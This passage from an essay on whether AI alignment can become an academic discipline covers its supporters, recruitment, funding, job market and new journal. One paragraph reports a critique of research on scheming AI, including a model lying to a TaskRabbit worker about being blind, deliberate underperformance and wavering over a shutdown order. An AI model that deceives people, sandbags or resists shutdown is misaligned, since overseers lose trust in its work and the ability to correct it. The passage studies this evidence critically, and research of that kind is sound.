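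The new methods of selection also depend on judges who know the subject. A committee can count papers in a field it doesn't understand, but it can't question a candidate about them at a blackboard. An established discipline has such judges in every department. Alignment has few, so a computer science department that adopted the theorists' proposal would have to bring in outside examiners or favor candidates whose work resembled its own. The route to academic posts in a new field could therefore become slower until enough departments had hired someone able to judge applicants.

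## Prestige, recruits and message: whether others accept the field

Until alignment has its own departments, people in other fields will decide whom universities hire, so their opinion of it matters. Three of Frickel and Gross's four propositions concern that opinion: whether senior scholars join the dissent, whether the movement has good places to recruit, and whether its message suits the people it has to persuade. Alignment does well on the first two and moderately well on the third, but its successes have done more to make it a recognized topic in machine learning than to make it a discipline.

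### Senior researchers who changed their minds

For more than a decade the movement had no leading AI researcher behind it. Yudkowsky held no university post, and many AI researchers dismissed Bostrom's book as mere philosophy. Krueger, the Montreal professor who wants alignment researchers to publish where outsiders can check their work, was a student when the book appeared and describes those years in his multi-part memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*.

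Stuart Russell began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, on a panel at a large AI conference, and wrote an article about it the next year with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. As co-author of the main AI textbook, he was the kind of secure insider Frickel and Gross have in mind. But the researchers around Krueger dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old fashioned AI," meaning the methods that came before machine learning. His prestige counted for little in machine learning, which was the fastest-growing part of AI.

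Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun led that part, and all three played down the risk. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, thought that people who worried about it had read too much science fiction. When Bengio sent the research group an article criticizing an open letter on AI risk, Krueger defended those who were worried, and the argument ran to 66 replies. Krueger also remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. Bengio soon came to think that a few people should probably study the problem, although other problems were more pressing.

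In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the Statement on AI Risk, which Krueger had initiated. Few movements have had dissenters of such high status. The statement's single sentence, quoted in MIRI's *The Problem*, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many other senior researchers signed, though LeCun did not.

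The timing fits the theory less well. Frickel and Gross expect complaints from senior researchers to help a movement emerge, but the alignment movement had existed for 13 years before Russell spoke out, so senior support seems to have helped it grow rather than emerge. The complaints also differ from those Frickel and Gross describe. Garfinkel wanted sociologists to do a different kind of sociology, whereas Hinton and Bengio mainly want governments and companies to slow down and take more care. Russell's center at Berkeley is the clearest case of a senior dissenter creating places for doctoral students.

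The most celebrated recent recruit is the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced after the ceremony that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. According to *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026), he had recently written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone. He had also stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he was unsure of the future of mathematics. He hopes to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI systems.

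Tsimerman's plan resembles what Ben-David and Collins called role hybridization, since he is taking the methods of a prestigious field into a newer one. Unlike Wundt, he did not move to a university chair. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that he thinks the best place to work on safety is inside a machine learning lab. The German magazine Spektrum, in *Zukunft der Mathematik*, reports that the move drew harsh criticism. Because Tsimerman is on leave from Toronto, he could still return and train students. For now, his move has given the subject prestige but taken a possible supervisor out of the university.

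Alignment therefore has all the prestige a movement needs. Its most famous supporters have used their prestige to argue for regulation or to back nonprofits and company research, and much less to press deans for professorships.

### Where recruits meet the field

Alignment also has plenty of the recruiting grounds that Frickel and Gross call micromobilization contexts. Student groups introduce undergraduates to the arguments, and career advisers such as 80,000 Hours point them toward jobs. Beginners can question experienced researchers on LessWrong within hours of their posts. After its twentyfold rise in applications, the mentoring program MATS is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer.

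Like the phage course at Cold Spring Harbor, MATS takes people trained in other subjects and quickly introduces them to a shared set of problems. Its ties to graduate programs are looser, however. It awards no degree, and its alumni may go on to a company or a nonprofit as easily as to a PhD. Some doctoral programs recruit directly. Saphra, the Harvard interpretability researcher, told Transformer that "academia is not hurting for students" who want to work on safety.

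The loose connection to any one kind of job may be part of the field's attraction. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, examines safety experiments, job adverts and co-author networks. It finds that researchers with both academic and company credentials connect universities and companies. It calls AI safety a "space between fields," where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments exchange people and resources, and it treats the vagueness of the work as useful rather than as a sign of immaturity. That vagueness would explain why recruitment is going so well, but it would also be an obstacle to becoming a discipline, which in Turner's sense has to train people for one kind of job.

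Other recruiting grounds are harder to enter. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have won "significant trust" from existing members. They can earn it by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, but the moderators say working on alignment professionally is not enough. A machine learning professor who had never used LessWrong would therefore have to build a reputation there first. Journals also turn people away, but they accept submissions from strangers and judge one paper at a time.

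Informal vetting has a similar effect. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knows is much easier than checking a stranger. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health, replying to the Effective Altruism Forum post *New talent is coming to AI safety*, reports that several people said former government employees were too rigid for AI work. That is one person's experience, but recruits like these might help a broad AI safety field win places in schools of public policy.

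The field may also be short of people to organize and teach. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* warns that many qualified people choose research over building the field, so some of the most promising organizing jobs are hard to fill. It adds that experience in such jobs counts for little elsewhere. In the phage group, Delbrück did research and also built the field.

Even with these limits, alignment does best on recruitment of the three. MATS turns away most applicants, so a shortage of interested people is unlikely to stop a discipline from forming. Applications are a less reliable guide to how many people want academic careers, since many applicants may want jobs at AI companies.

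### What the message won and what it cost

Alignment most needed to persuade machine learning researchers, but its founding argument suited them badly because it implied that their own work might end in catastrophe. Some supporters toned the argument down. In the email argument with Bengio, Krueger complained that the research priorities attached to the open letter lacked urgency, and guessed that this was deliberate, to win wider support.

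The milder message partly worked. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, open mockery gave way to politeness in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared and a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on the subject. When Krueger told people at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would call that cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult.

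Language models then attracted researchers to alignment when argument had not. By Krueger's account, interest surged from about 2020, when researchers could see that large models had abilities that were hard to bring out reliably and that solving this problem was worth money. For a while, professors told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time, as Krueger had seen happen in the early days of deep learning. Within a few years most of the field had accepted alignment as a central technical problem, usually with the proviso that it posed no threat to human survival.

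This version gave alignment a standing in machine learning that its founders had not achieved in 20 years, but most newcomers did not take up the concern about extinction that had motivated the founders. It also became harder to tell safety research from work on better products, since a model that follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. Krueger, who had done early research on learning rewards from people, thought the popular methods did little to show that a system could be trusted. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers.

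Krueger took part in these events and is not neutral about them. A skeptical professor could reply that the field accepted only the parts of alignment that had evidence behind them. It is also hard to credit the framing with much of the success, because by Krueger's own account the decisive change was in the technology. Still, the story fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that ideas spread further when they suit existing research traditions.

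The original message has since regained some acceptance. From 2021 and especially 2022, established researchers began to approach Krueger with serious worries about extinction, and many of them signed the 2023 statement, which mentioned extinction explicitly. But by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, the statement presented the risk as a matter for governments, not as a reason for universities to train a new kind of scholar.

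The word "safety" has also helped the field gain allies, partly because it can mean many things. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls it a boundary object, a term that lets groups work together without agreeing on a definition. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety covered discrimination and the ordinary failures of systems in use, while in a California bill two years later it mostly meant preventing mass casualties and very large financial damage. Wang points out that a model could meet the requirements of either document and fail those of the other.

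Frickel and Gross expect a movement's framing to settle what the movement stands for. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a study of where social workers might fit into the technology industry, observes that the name for the concern has changed from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety. It takes this instability as one sign that none of these communities has yet become a discipline.

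The result on framing is therefore mixed. Computer science departments have accepted alignment as part of making models work, which gives them little reason to want a separate department for it.

### Whether the field is closed

Critics of AI safety see problems beyond its message. In April 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of how AI safety produces and spreads its ideas in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the journal First Monday. They examined community-building through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival had merged into one "epistemic community," with shared values and ways of deciding what is true.

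On this account the four activities reinforce one another. A student can find the community through a forum, get career advice from its members, read its forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and then enter a competition its funders set up. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and has a large influence on policy for its size. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed has since estimated that about a fifth of the people on recent versions of TIME magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety, which could lead readers to mistake a minority view for the consensus.

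Ahmed and colleagues studied places where the community gathers. This is a good way to learn how members keep one another committed, but a poorer way to learn how many alignment researchers work elsewhere, such as academics who publish at machine-learning conferences and never visit the forums. Shared values and methods are also normal in a young specialty, and the phage group had them. It matters more whether outside criticism can change the community's conclusions.

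Celia Ford, who wrote Transformer's article on insularity, doubts that it often does. Ford describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners, and where groupthink can pass for truth. Ford also thinks the field has given up something valuable by doing without peer review and long training, which help scientists earn the public's trust. Some academics were already suspicious. Saphra compared the old attitude toward alignment to the wariness people feel when someone tries to convert them to a religion.

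The most detailed criticism concerns research results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s. In the most famous of those studies, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird," which many people took for an invented phrase. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to go further with a chimpanzee named Nim. But when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting them without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. After Terrace published, funding for ape-language research collapsed.

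Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the scheming literature. OpenAI's GPT-4 is often said to have tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to the worker about being blind, but a researcher had suggested the site and done the browsing for the model. In a well-known study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so it may have been following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a model given two conflicting goals wavers over a choice of two desserts as it does over an order to shut down. If so, wavering over shutdown is weaker evidence of a drive to survive. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had yet passed formal peer review.

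They still think future AI systems might scheme, and they ask for better methods because the danger is serious. They also credit the field with high standards for releasing data and code, and note that more papers now include control conditions. They are insiders, working at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies these risks. Terrace was also an insider, and had begun as an enthusiast. A small community can correct itself if some of its members check the evidence carefully and publish what they find, though the ape-language researchers went through years of excitement first.

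Defenders of the field's habits make three main replies. The first is speed, since Hobbhahn's complaint about conferences was that they are slow. The second is trust, because people who know one another can share half-finished or sensitive results and hire quickly. The third is history. Ford grants that the field's few researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, so it is unsurprising that they all know one another. Academics form couples and cliques too. Krueger's experience in Montreal strengthens the historical reply, because people who were mocked in the ordinary venues had good reason to build their own.

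These replies explain how the field became insular, but they are weaker reasons for it to stay that way. Speed is a reason to post results early, not to restrict who may respond to them on a forum. Hiring acquaintances may suit a team of five, but it wastes talent when thousands of strangers apply. The small talent pool was a good explanation in 2015, but the growth in MATS applications has made it a poor one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials publicly, so that outsiders could check the claims of even a close-knit group. Such a code would need journals, funders or employers to enforce it.

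### The gap between safety and ethics

AI safety researchers' most natural allies may be those in AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased hiring software and with who should answer for them. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out those on safety or ethics. The resulting 6,442 papers were split almost evenly between the two fields, and 9.5 percent contained keywords for both.

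Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together. Of these links, 83.1 percent were between authors in the same group. About half would have been expected if authors had paired up at random, since the groups were similar in size. They also counted how many pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships. Only 16.9 percent were, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned at random.

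Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the two groups. They take this as a sign that the connection is fragile, but the figure was still 52.9 percent with random labels, so most of the concentration comes from the way AI researchers collaborate in general. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists, which suggests that "schism," Roytburg and Miller's word for the divide, is too strong. However, their data exclude preprints and forum posts, where the alignment researchers with the fewest academic ties tend to publish, so the true gap could be wider.

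The two sides disagree partly about substance. Critics in AI ethics argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers complain that demands for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Krueger traces the rift to the mid-2010s, when people began to treat concern for one kind of harm as a loss for the other. He rejects the newer charge that AI companies invented the extinction story to promote their products, because the worry is older than the companies.

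Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) were more hopeful. They thought the two groups had similar goals and the greater difficulty was finding the right people and expertise on the other side. They welcomed the conferences of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where Roytburg and Miller presented their study, but felt safety still dominated there because "the safety groups have money and presence."

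A joint field of safety and ethics would have about twice as many conference papers as safety alone, which would help it meet Jacobs's condition of breadth. But it would give many of the hiring votes to people who consider the risk of extinction a distraction.

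## Posts, money and journals: what alignment has and lacks

Famous supporters and eager recruits help a movement only if it can employ people and publish their findings. Frickel and Gross's remaining proposition covers these resources, including secure academic posts. Alignment now has plenty of money and a growing number of places to publish. But it has very few academic posts of its own, and its biggest donor mostly funds other things.

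### How many people work on the problem

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. Technical AI safety includes computer security and tests for dangerous capabilities, so the number working on alignment itself is smaller.

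McAleese listed 70 organizations, guessed the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and fitted a curve to the yearly totals since 2010. The curve rises by 21 percent a year. But McAleese assumed every organization had always been its present size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. This assumption inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese's separate estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply about 26 percent a year, although some of that increase comes from organizations missing from the first count.

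The 2025 total is probably too low as well. McAleese gave Anthropic 40 safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. These figures surprised several readers, one of whom put Google DeepMind's team above 40. Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised the estimates for past years at each revision, and inferred that the latest count might be short by 50 to 100 percent. When readers on the Effective Altruism Forum named more organizations, McAleese replied in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the search had not found them. McAleese also listed 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, while the institute reports more than 100 technical recruits on *The Alignment Project*, the website of a grant program it leads.

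Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If the field kept growing at 21 percent, it would have about 730 technical staff now. The true number is probably higher, because spending on AI safety has grown much faster.

Where people work matters more for a discipline than how many of them there are. The 16 active university groups in McAleese's table have 131 members, about 22 percent of the total. Four AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) account for 90 people, or 15 percent, and the UK institute for another 8 percent. More than half work at nonprofits and smaller firms. If readers' corrections are right, the AI companies' share is larger than the table shows and the universities' share is smaller.

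Most members of a university research group are students and postdoctoral researchers on short contracts, and most alignment groups have a single professor, so the 131 people probably hold a few dozen lasting posts at most. The groups are spread over about a dozen universities, whereas even astronomy, a small discipline, had degree programs at 119 American institutions.

In another respect the figure is too small, because it omits professors who spend part of their time on alignment, the people Leech thought earlier counts had ignored. They may well do useful work, but they don't need a discipline of alignment to keep doing it.

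### Who is hiring, and for what

Few recent academic job adverts have "AI safety" in the title. The University of York published one in June 2026 for a permanent post in computer science (*Lecturer in AI Safety*, 2026). The new lecturer would join a group that has spent nearly four decades on safety assurance, the work of showing that complex computer systems are safe enough to use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warned that this safety-engineering tradition could exclude much of the theoretical work on power-seeking AI. An alignment researcher could apply, but someone who had studied self-driving cars would probably fit the group better.

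"Trustworthy AI" is a more common label. *Tenure-Track Faculty in Trustworthy AI (f/m/d) 2026/2027* advertised posts at CISPA, a German research center for cybersecurity. The posts are unusually generous, with money for three full-time researchers during a five-year path to the equivalent of an endowed chair. CISPA's list of welcome subjects starts with the security, privacy and safety of AI models, but it also includes computer vision. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, used the same label in *Tenure-Track Assistant Professor in Trustworthy AI*, an advertisement for a post in information systems that starts in August 2027.

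Other universities attach safety to a broader post or give it a different meaning. Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* lists "AI Safety & Trustworthiness" as one of five areas of interest, but that area covers adversarial attacks, platform integrity and bot detection, not alignment. For its *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)* (2025), the University of Arizona's College of Information Science wanted expertise either in cybersecurity or in trustworthy, explainable or fair AI. The University of Georgia's computer science department is recruiting a specialist in AI security.

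Alignment appears by name in a more junior post, an engineering research job at the University of Oxford in September 2026 that was open to people with experience in alignment, scalable oversight or several other areas. It is the only one of these jobs for which the university said it would value papers from established AI safety venues as well as the main machine-learning conferences. Another Oxford job, for a research assistant on AI technical safety in the computer science department, paid £35,681 to £39,424 a year.

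So alignment is most visible in the jobs that researchers hold before they become professors. Nine adverts are too few to measure the market, and an alignment researcher may still win a professorship advertised under machine learning. But the universities that stated a requirement asked for doctorates in computer science, machine learning, information science or cybersecurity, and none asked for one in alignment. For now, existing departments are hiring safety researchers into their own disciplines, as we would expect if those disciplines were absorbing alignment.

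The professors who already work on alignment took the same route. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, but he is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Vincent Conitzer, who directs a laboratory on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon, is a professor of computer science. If either left, his department could replace him with someone in robotics or computer graphics.

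New endowed chairs could also give alignment permanent posts, since a donor can specify the subject. Harvey Mudd College in California is filling one, the *Segal Endowed Professorship in AI* (2026), but its donors named it for artificial intelligence in general.

Much of the training specific to alignment takes place outside degree programs. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* examines the projects offered by four short programs, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, to see what research senior people are training newcomers to do. Fellowships can train people faster than a doctorate, but they don't give graduates the credential that a faculty search committee would require.

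### Fewer computing students

Computer science enrollment is falling, as the blog Computational Complexity noted in its advice to this year's job applicants, so the departments most likely to hire alignment researchers have a weaker case for expanding.

A computer science department may respond to falling enrollment by moving its remaining vacancies toward AI, which could help an individual alignment researcher. But the decline makes a separate alignment department less likely, because a dean with empty seats in computer science has little reason to open a smaller unit that would compete for the same students.

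The fall could also block careers, which Ben-David and Collins argue pushes researchers into neighboring fields. At present, though, computer scientists can move to AI companies and nonprofits much more easily than to posts in philosophy or public policy.

### A billion dollars, and where it goes

Coefficient Giving, the main donor to independent AI safety work, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. These totals are much larger than the $205 million that Transformer reported for work on advanced AI since January 2024, probably because Transformer counted fewer kinds of grant or stopped counting earlier.

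The largest grants have gone to independent organizations. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. It also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. An initial $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields Medalist who joined OpenAI, set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The foundation approved that grant 12 days after first discussing it.

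Coefficient Giving's reasons for moving quickly also explain why it has not put this money into professorships. It thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and that money is worth more to an organization now than in two years. A university usually needs a year or more to fill a post, and several more to decide whether to make it permanent. The foundation also encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent, and those higher salaries make university posts harder to fill.

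The same $160 million could endow the salaries of roughly 47 professors. Harvey Mudd's new chair pays up to $135,000 a year, and a college that spends 4 percent of an endowment each year needs about $3.4 million to pay that salary indefinitely. Benefits, students and computing would reduce the number of posts, perhaps by more than half, but even 20 permanent posts would outnumber the university groups in McAleese's table.

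Donors therefore have enough money to create posts, provided universities agree. Whether they should depends largely on how soon they expect powerful AI, since a professor hired in 2028 would have little time to contribute if it arrived in 2029.

### The Alignment Project

Government grants reach universities more directly. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, is the clearest test so far of how many academics want to work on alignment. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and passed the full proposals to expert reviewers. Sixty applications, about one in thirteen, won grants.

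The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000. Winners could also receive help from a researcher at the institute and computing power, which partly makes up for equipment that universities cannot afford.

The winners come from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Economics professors Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. They are also studying memory, because a designer can make an AI system forget things on purpose, which an employer can't do with a person. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. They hope developers could use it to predict and then steer what a model becomes. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, won a grant for an AI system in which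 one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

Applications came from 466 institutions, which shows far wider interest than a count of a dozen universities would suggest. Some applicants may have adapted existing projects to fit the money, as researchers often do. A grant of this kind also draws people into alignment without moving them out of their own disciplines. When the money runs out, Bergemann and Morris will still be economists, and their students will look for jobs in economics.

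Regular funding is one of the marks of an institutionalized field, and the Alignment Project has yet to provide it. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the winners, it promised to open applications for another round in the summer. By August 2026 applications were closed, and the institute's website said that a similar program was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. The institute also has two smaller schemes. According to its *Grants*, the Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 for a project on AI security, and an earlier program on risks to society chose 20 projects before it closed. A university can plan a research group much more easily around a yearly competition than around a series of one-off competitions.

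AI companies are also paying for outside research. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, arguing that no single organization can make AI safe and that some ideas are better pursued outside the leading companies. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian government bodies, and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits help professors who have students but no computing budget, though they can't be used to pay the students.

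### Whether the field could survive the loss of a donor

A self-sustaining field can attract money and people without depending on one small group or funder. Alignment can attract people this way, since strangers in 42 countries apply for its grants, but it is less clear that it can attract money this way. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than 25 times as much in 2026 alone as the £27 million (about $36 million) in the Alignment Project. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because Coefficient Giving's total also includes security and fieldbuilding, but no other source of independent funding comes close. Resolution began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, and its founders hope to find others once they have results.

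More donors may be coming. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, forecasts that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, and Anthropic did so in November 2026. The $40 billion would be spread across all charitable causes, and Berger presented it as a model's estimate rather than a promise.

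The new donors, however, would be rich for the same reason as the old ones. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how badly the field would suffer if the leading companies lost 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person who discussed the question with Chen got an estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that the chance of such a loss was 10 percent, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that even the established donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who made their first fortunes from Skype and Facebook, now have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, having ten donors instead of one would make the field's funding only slightly safer.

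Chen also collected a comment that a crash might be tolerable because funding would then matter much less, presumably since slower AI would leave more time. That is a reasonable view for someone trying to prevent a near-term catastrophe. A crash would be worse for a discipline, which has to keep employing people while its subject is out of fashion. Those years would also give slow academic research its best chance of being finished before it was needed.

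Parts of the field would survive such a crash. AI companies would still need models that follow instructions, governments would probably keep their institutes, and tenured professors would keep their salaries. The nonprofits, the mentoring programs and the new journal would be most at risk. Alignment is partly self-sustaining, but the part most independent of AI companies' judgment relies the most on AI wealth.

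University posts would reduce this risk, because student fees and public budgets pay for them. But AI poses a different risk to these posts. If AI is one reason computing enrollment has fallen, the technology that enriches the donors is also driving students away from the departments most likely to hire alignment researchers.

### A journal for theory

Before 2026, alignment researchers who wanted a formal publication had to choose among machine-learning conferences, workshops that carry little weight with hiring committees, and journals in other subjects whose editors seldom knew the alignment literature. The founders of the *Alignment Journal* wanted a venue with a conference's prestige, a forum's speed and a good journal's thoroughness. They began with invited papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

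Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run the journal, and a board of eight senior editors decides what it publishes. The board includes Hadfield-Menell, Daniel Murfet of Resolution and Timaeus, the Stanford engineering professor Benjamin Van Roy, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI agents. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Conitzer and Tsimerman. A computer science department would take this board seriously. Its members also know one another's work, and several have jobs with AI companies or with the nonprofits whose researchers will submit papers.

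The editors plan to pay reviewers, which academic journals rarely do. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent report, and another $100 for each week the report arrived before the four-week deadline. A sound report on a 20-page paper, delivered in three weeks, would earn $600. The editors expected to spend about $3,000 on reviewing for each paper. In a trial at a 2025 conference, with lower rates and no bonus for speed, reviewers sent their first reports promptly but took much longer to answer the authors' replies. Payment is also a limited incentive because many government researchers and some foreign students cannot accept it.

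One reviewer of each accepted paper will write a public abstract describing the paper's strengths, its weaknesses and the kind of reader it would help. Authors can dispute the wording, but if they lose, they must accept it or withdraw the paper. A committee of computer scientists who cannot judge an alignment paper themselves could find a frank summary by a named expert more useful than the journal's title. Researchers can also volunteer to review any paper listed on the journal's website, which may bring in the strangers that Krueger wanted alignment researchers to face.

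### What the editors will not publish

The journal's scope is much narrower than its name suggests. Its editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as theorems, impossibility results or precise conceptual arguments. They also welcome failed attempts if the author can explain why they failed. This helps people working on hard problems, who often have nothing else to report.

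They will reject several kinds of paper without review, including benchmarks, evaluations of a model's abilities with no theoretical advance, training techniques judged mainly by performance, and interpretability papers that describe what is inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They are also unlikely to review papers on ethics and governance for now. Much alignment research falls into one of these groups, so most researchers will still have to send their papers to machine-learning conferences.

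The editors have in effect reversed the preference that Wentworth complained about, and the journal is a sister project of ILIAD, the conference he held up as a model. But the supply of suitable papers may be small. The active groups that McAleese classed under agent foundations, the theory of ideal agents, had eight people in total in 2025, and MIRI's ten-person research group had closed in 2024. The journal probably needs to attract mathematicians, economists and physicists from outside the field, and it can do so, as the Alignment Project did.

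Concern for reputation affected even this journal's planning. A reader asked whether it would take speculative philosophy, which the reader considered central to alignment. The organizers replied that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new journal in a technical field. They later listed moral philosophy among the welcome subjects, provided the work is rigorous. Still, the exchange shows how a journal designed for neglected problems can come under pressure to favor those whose answers outsiders can check.

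A paper in the *Alignment Journal* cannot also appear in another journal or conference, although the editors will consider a much-expanded version of a conference paper. A doctoral student who needs publications that any computer science department will recognize may therefore send their best work elsewhere until the journal has a reputation, which it can only acquire by publishing such work. Most new journals face this problem, and they usually address it by recruiting prominent editors.

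Its money comes from the field's existing donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also contributes to the Alignment Project, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added more, and the research company NTT Research has given in-kind help. The organizers have said that direct support from an AI company would not be worth the risk of bias, though they might consider personal gifts from company employees. They hope to attract a broad range of funders eventually.

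### Conferences

Established conferences are making some room for alignment. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a large general AI conference, gave alignment its own submission schedule for the 2026 meeting. AAAI's *AI Alignment Timetable for Authors* set a deadline of August 1, 2025, for full papers and November 8 for final decisions, a little over three months later. Hobbhahn considered about that long a delay too slow, but accepted papers count as publications that computer science departments already recognize. A separate call for papers also makes it easier to find reviewers who know the subject, though AAAI's organizers can drop it if they prefer another topic.

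The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which began in 2024, runs its own conferences. It has about three staff, according to McAleese's list. Its subject is wider than alignment, so its meetings could help build a joint field of safety and ethics. They would do less to certify alignment researchers, since the reviewers and audience would have trained in many subjects.

Alignment researchers do not yet control any venue as prestigious as the machine-learning conferences, so people outside the field partly set its standards, much as they partly control its posts.

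| Condition | Status in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senior supporters | Met | Hinton, Bengio and Russell have warned publicly about the risk |
| Places to recruit | Met | Mentoring programs turn away most applicants |
| A message that suits its audience | Partly met | Most machine-learning researchers accept alignment as a technical problem, usually without the worry about extinction |
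| A base of university researchers | Partly met | About 131 people in 16 groups in 2025, probably with a few dozen lasting posts |
| Plentiful money | Met | Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 |
| Money that doesn't depend on one small group | Partly met | Companies and governments pay for some work, but independent research relies on a few donors with AI wealth |
| Regular public grants | Partly met | The Alignment Project funded 60 projects, with no similar round expected in 2026 |
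| A journal | Partly met | The *Alignment Journal* is new and excludes most experimental work |
| Conferences | Partly met | AAAI gave alignment its own call for papers, but it controls the call |
| University posts reserved for alignment researchers | Lacking | Adverts place safety inside computing, information science and security |
| A doctorate in alignment that employers require | Lacking | Universities want doctorates in existing subjects |

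## Which fields won a place in universities, and how long it took

Several older fields once had money and journals but few university posts, as alignment does now, and only some of them went on to win a place in universities. Their histories give a rough idea of how long that takes and what can prevent it.

### Ten technologies, year by year

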